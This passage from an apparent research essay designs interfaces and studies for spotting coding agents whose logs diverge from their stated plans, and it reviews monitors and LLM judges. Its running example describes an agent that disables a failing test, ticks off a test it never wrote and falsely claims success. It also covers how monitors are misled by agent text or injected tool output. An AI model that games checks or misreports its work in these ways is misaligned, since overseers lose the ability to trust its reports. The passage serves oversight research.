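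The errors should be of several kinds, because the groupings probably have different strengths. Using the login bug, reasonable predictions would be:

| Planted error | Example | Display likely to help most |
|---|---|---|
| Empty step | The agent ticks "Write a test" without writing one | Declared, because the step contains no actions |
| Harmful unplanned action | The agent disables a failing test | Inferred, if the edit gets its own segment |
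| Wrong detail in a sensible step | The patch ends sessions after 3 minutes instead of 30 | Neither |
| False result | The agent tests an old copy of the project and reports success | Neither |

If people caught more of the last two kinds with either grouping, it would most likely be because the display left them more time to inspect individual actions.

Both displays should have about the same number of top-level groups and open to the same log entries. Otherwise, one might perform better only because it shows more detail. The researchers should also leave the segmenter's mistakes in place, since users would encounter them too. The Magentic-UI researchers wrote their annotations by hand, and a working system might produce worse ones.

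Each participant could review 12 runs, four with each display, and two of each four would contain an error. No one should see both versions of the same run, and every run should appear equally often in each display, so that one display doesn't get the easier tasks. At about four minutes per run, the session would take under an hour. Participants shouldn't see their results until the end, because people in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues resolved 28% of silent defects before learning how they had done and 51% afterwards.

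The number of participants depends on how small a difference the researchers want to detect. If p₁ and p₂ are the detection rates with two displays, the number of flawed runs that people must review with each display is roughly:

```
n = (a + b)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²
```

The constant a limits false positives, and b sets the chance of detecting a real difference. Three displays make three pairs to compare, so a is about 2.39 instead of the usual 1.96, and b is 0.84 for an 80% chance. To tell 50% from 65%, n is about 222 flawed runs per display. If each person reviews two flawed runs per display, that requires 111 people, around nine times as many as in any of the Magentic-UI studies. The exact number depends on how similar one person's answers are to each other.

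The main measure should be whether people identify the planted error. A participant who rejects the run for an unrelated reason hasn't caught it. The clean runs would show how often each display causes false alarms, which matters because a reviewer could "catch" every error by rejecting every run. Researchers should also record which groups people open, how long they take and how confident they are. They should report these results separately for caught and missed errors, because the extra confidence in the third Magentic-UI study would have been easy to overlook in an overall average.

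Language models could help choose suitable runs before the main experiment. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a model in place of human readers to reconstruct a log from the agent's final report, and the model recovered about a fifth of the log. A model could also flag planted errors that are too obvious or impossible to find. It couldn't show whether people would get bored, trust a green tick or stop after the first few groups.

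The combined display might do worse than either grouping alone. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), eight people supervising agents said they switched between a panel showing the agent's written plan and another showing its live actions, and often missed actions as the screen changed. Reviewing a finished run is easier because nothing moves, but two sets of labels still take longer to read than one. The experiment should therefore compare the displays both with equal reviewing time and with no time limit.

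Detection rates would probably be lower in everyday use than in this experiment, where participants would know to look for errors and half of the runs would contain one. Someone who has accepted 50 good runs in a row has less reason to open the groups in the next one.

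## Using the two groupings to check each other

A declared grouping can reveal that the agent skipped a promised step, and an inferred grouping can reveal work that it never promised. An interface that builds both can compare them and show the user where they differ. None of the systems described so far does all of this, although most of the parts exist. The comparison helps only if the segmenter's mistakes differ from the agent's. Even then, the two groupings can match and still be false, so the interface also has to check for evidence that each step took place.

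### From two groupings to a short list

The interface would work as follows:

1. Freeze the plan. The interface saves every version as the agent sends it.
2. Segment the log. A segmenter that can't see the plan divides the actions into groups.
3. Match segments to steps. Another program, which sees both, links each segment to the steps it helped carry out, or to none.
4. Sort the disagreements. The program looks for evidence of each step and separates serious differences from routine ones.
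5. Show the serious ones, each with a link to the actions involved.

Codex's plan updates appear in the log as tool calls, so the interface has to remove them before the segmenter reads the log. A segmenter that has read "Write a test that reproduces the bug" may look for actions to group under that name. If it finds some, its agreement with the agent means very little.

The matching program should compare the actions in a segment as well as its name. Suppose a segment named "Get the failing test to pass" contains five actions, of which three run tests, one installs a package and one edits a test file. Its name is a reasonable match for the planned step "Run the tests", but only three of its actions fit that step. By checking the actions, the program can match the three test runs and leave the other two unplanned. Oota and colleagues match a whole plan to the log at once, so that a plausible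 but wrong early match can't cause wrong matches for later steps.

The program must also be able to leave an action unmatched. Zheng and colleagues' AgentPProf follows a similar rule when it links an agent's tool calls to events on the computer, leaving the link blank if the recorded evidence is ambiguous or contradictory. A forced match would be worse here, because it would make an unplanned action look like proof that the agent followed its plan.

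### What the segmenter should read

Anthropic faced a similar choice when it built a program that blocks dangerous actions before Claude Code carries them out. According to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the program reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's text or the results of those calls. Anthropic removed the agent's text so that a claim in it, such as that the user had implicitly approved a deletion, couldn't lead the program to a bad decision. It removed the results because a web page or file may contain an attacker's instructions.

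When Anthropic also gave the program the agent's messages and the tool results, the program became worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user wanted. Because Anthropic added both together, the test doesn't show which one caused the decline. When given only the tool calls, the program missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it also blocked actions the user had plainly asked for.

A segmenter needs the results more than Anthropic's program does, because it has to describe how the work went, while Anthropic's program only decides whether to allow the next action. In the login-bug run, the agent used the same test command three times, and only the results show that the first two attempts failed and the third passed with one test skipped.

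| What the segmenter reads | What it learns about the login bug | What it loses or risks |
|---|---|---|
| Commands only | The agent edited a test so that it would be skipped | Whether any test passed, and where the agent got the names and values it used |
| Commands and results | The test failed before the edit, and the run passed after it | The agent's reasons; results can also carry an attacker's text |
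| Commands, results and the agent's text | The agent's reason, such as that the test was outdated | Independence, because the label may repeat the reason as a fact |

Even the second option isn't free of the agent's account. For example, the agent can run a script that prints "All checks passed", and that message then appears in the log as a result.

Removing the agent's text doesn't make a poor judge accurate. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) asked five language models to spot customer-service runs in which the agent falsely claimed success. Advani measured them by AUROC, the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5. No judge scored above 0.65 with any prompt, including one that left out everything the agent had written. The best judge scored 0.54 on a second benchmark, where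 the judges saw only the agent's calls to apps and had to tell false claims of success from admitted failures.

The judges relied on different misleading signs in the two tests. In the customer service test, they rated runs with confident closing language as more complete, whatever the outcome. In the other test, where they saw only app calls, they seemed to treat longer and more complex sequences as a sign of success.

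But the agent's text can also help expose a failure. Advani trained a simple classifier on word frequencies in closing messages from runs with known outcomes, and it reached 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. In OpenAI's experiment, the monitor caught more misbehaviour when it could read the agent's reasoning. The best compromise is probably to segment the log using only commands and results, then attach the agent's text as its stated reasons without changing the segments. A developer could also run the segmenter again with the text included. If "skip test" became "clean up outdated test", the change would show where the agent's account had affected the label.

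### Different models, similar mistakes

Running the segmenter and the matching program on a different model from the agent is sensible, but it may help less than expected. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models shared more errors when they came from the same developer, had the same base architecture, or were individually more accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as their capabilities increase, and that model judges favour models similar to themselves. Two leading models from rival companies may therefore make many of the same mistakes.

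Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then:

```
share both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))
```

The formula can also describe an agent and its checker. Suppose an agent fails to carry out 1,000 steps and ticks 100 of them anyway, so p₁ is 10%. A checker wrongly accepts 5% of uncompleted steps overall. The number of false ticks it catches depends heavily on the correlation.

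| Correlation between errors | False ticks the checker accepts | False ticks it catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (unrelated) | 5 | 95 |
| 0.26 | 22 | 78 |
| 0.36 | 29 | 71 |
| 0.69 (the highest possible here) | 50 | 50 |

The two middle values are averages from the same paper, in which the researchers judged each model's view with a simple classifier that reads its internal activity. The correlation was 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. In this example, a checker from another family would catch seven more false ticks. Halving the checker's error rate while keeping the correlation at 0.36 would help slightly more, cutting the false ticks it accepts from 29 to 19.

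The measured benefit of mixing families was smaller still. Two models from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, compared with 8.9% for two models from different families. With another type of classifier, mixed pairs did slightly worse (8.9% against 8.4%). Gorbett and colleagues used short, fixed claims, such as statements about which of two numbers is larger, and warn that errors may correlate more when one model judges another's work. Developers should therefore choose a checker mainly for its accuracy on agent logs and expect only a small benefit from using a different model family.

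Using a different kind of program doesn't guarantee independent errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with cheaper automated judges, and the language models also made nearly all of one such judge's confident errors. AgentPProf's statistical segmenter can't be influenced by a persuasive explanation, so its errors may well differ from a language model's, but no published test appears to have measured this.

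### When the groups match but the account is false

B-cubed, the score that measures how well a segmenter agrees with human annotators, can also compare the two groupings. The table shows this comparison for the login bug, with the declared grouping as the reference.

| Actions | Size of inferred group | Size of declared group | Precision for each action | Recall for each action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
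| 1–3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5–9 | 5 | 6 | 1 | 5/6 |
| 10 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1/6 |

Averaged over the ten actions, precision is 1.0 and recall is 0.83, so F1 is 0.91. This score is very high even though the agent disabled one test and never wrote another that it had promised.

The unwritten test doesn't lower the score because the score is an average over actions, and an empty step has none. The agent could tick off ten more steps it never carried out and still score 0.91. Disabling the other test doesn't lower it either, since the score depends on how the actions are grouped and not on what they did. If action 8 had corrected a typing error in the test instead of disabling it, the groups and the score would be the same.

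A low score can mislead too. If the agent had done the same work but ticked off every step at the end, all ten actions would fall into one declared group and F1 would drop to 0.53. The score might help a developer find agents that update their plans late, but it doesn't test whether any label is true.

### Looking for evidence of each step

To test the labels, the interface has to decide what the log should contain if the agent carried out each step.

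| Step | Evidence to look for | What the log contains |
|---|---|---|
| Find the cause | The agent read the code it later changed | It opened auth.py in action 2, but this doesn't show that it found the right cause |
| Write a test that reproduces the bug | A new test that fails before the patch | No matching action |
| Patch the code | An edit to the login code | The edit in action 4, with no evidence that it fixed the bug |
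| Run the tests | A full test run after the patch, with its result | Two full runs that failed (5 and 7) and one that passed with a test skipped (9) |

A developer could write rules for common steps, such as running tests. For unusual steps, a language model would have to propose what evidence to require, preferably before it is given the log, so that it can't fit the requirement to what the agent did.

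Where possible, ordinary code should measure what the agent did, and a language model should only interpret what the agent claimed. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) takes this approach with agents that review a set of files. A program records which files' contents reached the agent, and a language model compares that list with the agent's report, without seeing the full log. If the agent missed some files, the model assigns one of three labels. "Overclaimed" means that the agent explicitly claimed to have read in full a file it never touched, and nothing else in the report excuses the gap. "Omission" means that the agent didn't mention the gap, and "admission" means that it disclosed it. An interface could likewise distinguish between steps that the agent falsely marked as done, steps it skipped without saying so, and steps it said it skipped.

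Some of the best evidence comes from outside the log. For the login bug, the interface could restore the skipped test and run all the tests on a clean copy of the finished code. This would also expose an agent that had tested an old copy of the project. Advani offers some indirect support for such checks. Agents falsely claimed success in 45% of failed airline tasks and 47% of failed retail tasks, but in 3% of failed telecom tasks, where a simulated user could check the result independently. The tasks differed in other ways, so the check may not explain the whole gap.

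When only a language model can judge the evidence, the interface can prompt it to judge a claim and its opposite separately. If the model marks both "the agent wrote a new test" and "the agent did not write a new test" as true, one of those answers must be wrong. Gorbett and colleagues use pairs like this to find shared errors without human labels. The check catches only contradictions, so a model still passes if it marks the false statement as true and the true one as false.

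### How accurate existing checkers are

Several published checkers compare an agent's plan or stated purpose with its actions. The rule-based verifier from Oota and colleagues agreed with two human annotators about as well (kappa of 0.31 and 0.34) as they agreed with each other (0.35). The annotators gave the same verdict on 71 of 100 runs, but their kappa implies they would have agreed on about 55 by chance. An interface shouldn't tell users that an agent skipped work based only on the verifier's result.

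The same researchers separately use a language model to score adherence, under two rules worth copying. No model grades its own runs, and a step counts as complete only if the agent's actions or their results support it, not just because the agent mentions it in its reasoning.

In *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (GPA stands for Goal-Plan-Action), Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025) use several language-model judges, each looking for one kind of problem. People had marked 281 errors in 59 logs from a research agent. Together, the judges found 95% of these errors and correctly located 86%, while a single general-purpose judge found at most 55%. Giving each judge a narrow question seems to help a lot.

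The judge for plan adherence found 58 of the 65 errors in its category, a recall of 0.89, but its precision was 0.52. Its scores on a three-level scale agreed with a person's 86% of the time. Jia and colleagues call it a "liberal" judge, best suited to debugging in which a person reviews every flag. The published figures are consistent with all 53 false positives being real errors of other kinds. The low precision may therefore be less serious than it looks, but the figures don't show how often the judge would flag a run with no errors.

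This judge needs a visible plan, so the researchers didn't use it on a coding agent and a data-analysis agent whose logs contained no explicit plan. Developers would have the same problem with agents that no longer send a checklist by default.

*Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) checks actions one at a time. Its "action mismatch" rule uses a language model to judge whether the next tool call fits the purpose of the agent's previous step, based on the type of action, the choice of tool and whether the action advances the task. If the stated purpose was "Run the tests" and the agent edited a test file, the rule should report a mismatch. But if the agent had just written "Skip the outdated test", the edit would match the purpose. The rule doesn't check whether the action fits what the agent promised the user at the start.

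Bi and colleagues tested this system on 303 runs with planted failures and reported its accuracy across ten types of failure combined. It found the exact step that caused the failure in 28–35% of runs and the right type of failure in 42–46%. A single model reading the whole log at once found the step in no more than about 3% of runs. Even so, a user who went straight to the step the system identified would be at the wrong step about two times in three. The check took between 25 seconds and about 12 minutes per log, which is acceptable for a finished run but slow for a live display.

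### Why most disagreements should stay quiet

Agents depart from their plans so often that an alarm for every disagreement would mostly interrupt users over ordinary work. Suppose 20 of 1,000 runs contain something serious. The table compares a check that flags any disagreement with one that flags only empty steps and consequential unplanned actions. The numbers are illustrative, and the last row assumes each alarm takes four minutes to review.

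| | Any disagreement | Empty steps and consequential actions only |
|---|---|---|
| Serious cases caught | 18 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Ordinary runs flagged | 588 of 980 (60%) | 49 of 980 (5%) |
| Total alarms | 606 | 65 |
| Share of alarms that are serious | 3% | 25% |
| Time to review them all | about 40 hours | just over 4 hours |

The narrower check raises 541 fewer alarms than the broader one but misses two additional serious cases. It is the better choice for most users, since few people would read 606 alarms carefully enough to notice those two cases. A hospital or bank might reasonably choose the broader check and pay someone to read the alarms.

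A 60% false-alarm rate is plausible. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated customer-support desk and tested a rule that required tool calls in a fixed order. The rule caught all 50 planted wrong-tool errors and flagged none of the clean runs, which followed a script. When a real agent did the work, the rule flagged 27 of the 47 runs that had passed every other rule. Real agents vary their methods, and a strict check flags that variation as a fault.

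The 5% rate would be much harder to achieve. Anthropic's program for blocking dangerous actions wrongly flags 0.4% of harmless ones. If those errors were independent, about a third of ordinary 100-action runs would contain at least one false alarm. To keep that share at 5%, the program could wrongly flag at most about one in 2,000 harmless actions.

An interface can get closer to 5% by checking fewer actions. Anthropic lets Claude Code read and search files, and edit files inside the project, without calling the program. Users can review project edits later in the code's version history. The default rules for other actions cover four kinds of danger: destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting outside code or services without good reason, and bypassing review or affecting other people's work.

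These rules are a good starting point for deciding which unplanned actions are consequential, but they would miss the worst action in the login bug example, which was disabling the test. That was an edit inside the project, so the program would never have examined it. A display meant to help users review finished work needs an extra rule for any change that weakens a check on the agent's own work, such as skipping a test.

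Anthropic's results also show a trade-off between false alarms and misses. A quick first pass wrongly flags 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of actions that overstep the user's wishes. A slower second look at the flagged actions cuts false alarms to 0.4% but raises misses to 17%. The estimate for misses is rough because it comes from only 52 real cases.

In most of the missed cases Anthropic examined, the program detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. A revised plan could cause the same error, because once an agent adds "Skip the outdated test" to its plan, disabling the test becomes a planned action. The interface should therefore check consequential actions against the last plan the user approved, or against the original request if the user approved none.

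There is some direct evidence that people miss dangerous actions among routine ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers approved or refused an agent's requests during a coding session. One request in each session contained a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, while an automated program caught 89%. Anthropic was promoting the program, and the testers had less to lose than people working on their own projects. But ordinary users also approve 93% of permission requests, so asking them to inspect more is unlikely to solve the problem.

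### Testing the check on clean runs

A developer who tests a combined check only on faulty runs can easily overrate it. Mohammadi planted single faults in correct runs and had language models judge both versions. One judge was given only the user's request and the agent's final reply. It flagged between 34% and 76% of the faults in four categories, even though those faults didn't change anything it was given. It flagged the correct versions just as often. A smaller model that was given every step flagged 99% of all the faults, but it also flagged every correct run.

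Mohammadi therefore recommends a paired measure:

```
paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged
                        − share of their clean versions flagged
```

The reply-only judge scored 0 on the faults that left the reply unchanged. When the same model could read every step and was told to check each one, it scored 1, flagging all 200 of those faults and none of the 100 clean runs. It was much worse at noticing promises the agent had invented in its final reply, so reading the steps didn't make it check the agent's claims.

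Even with this result, performance in everyday use remains very uncertain. If 5% of runs were faulty, every alarm from the step-reading judge would be correct at the measured rates. But 100 clean runs are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of 3.6%, at which only 55% of its alarms would be correct. For the reply-only judge, the figure would be 9%. A test of the combined check should plant empty steps and harmful unplanned actions, keep a clean copy of each run, and use far more than 100 clean runs.

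### Three ways to show the disagreements

An interface can show the plan first and mark the exceptions. For the login bug, it might look like this:

```
  Find the cause                          actions 1–3
! Write a test that reproduces the bug    marked complete; no matching action found
  Patch the code                          action 4
! Run the tests                           actions 5, 7, 9; last run skipped one test
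    ! not in plan: disabled a failing test    action 8
      not in plan: installed a package        action 6
  Not in plan: saved changes (commit)     action 10
```

Each action number would be a link. The link for action 8 should also open the test runs just before and after it, which help show what the edit was for. The display has no green ticks because people reviewing agents' work can become more confident without catching more errors. An unmarked step means only that the program found no serious disagreement.

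Another option is to show the log first, with inferred segments as headings and the agent's stated reasons underneath. The segment "Get the failing test to pass" could have the note "Agent's stated step: Run the tests". Any empty steps would have to go in a separate list. The third option is to put the two groupings side by side.

| Display | Works best when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Plan first, exceptions marked | The user approved the plan and wants to know whether the agent kept to it | Poor headings if the agent changed its approach many times |
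| Log first, reasons attached | The agent had no plan, or soon abandoned it | Empty steps are easy to overlook |
| Side by side | Someone is investigating a particular disagreement | Two sets of labels to read and compare |

The plan-first display is probably the best default when a user has approved a plan, because the user already knows the steps and can quickly see what is missing. If most of the log matches no step, the interface should switch to the log-first display, since the plan no longer describes the work. The side-by-side display is better kept for when the user opens a point where the two groupings disagree. No published experiment appears to have compared these three displays, so these preferences are informed guesses.

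None of the displays would draw attention to a patch that ends login sessions after 3 minutes instead of 30, because the plan includes a patch, the segmenter detects an edit to the session expiry, and the log records that edit. The interface can still show the changed line beside "Patch the code", where a user who knows how long a session should last might notice the wrong number.
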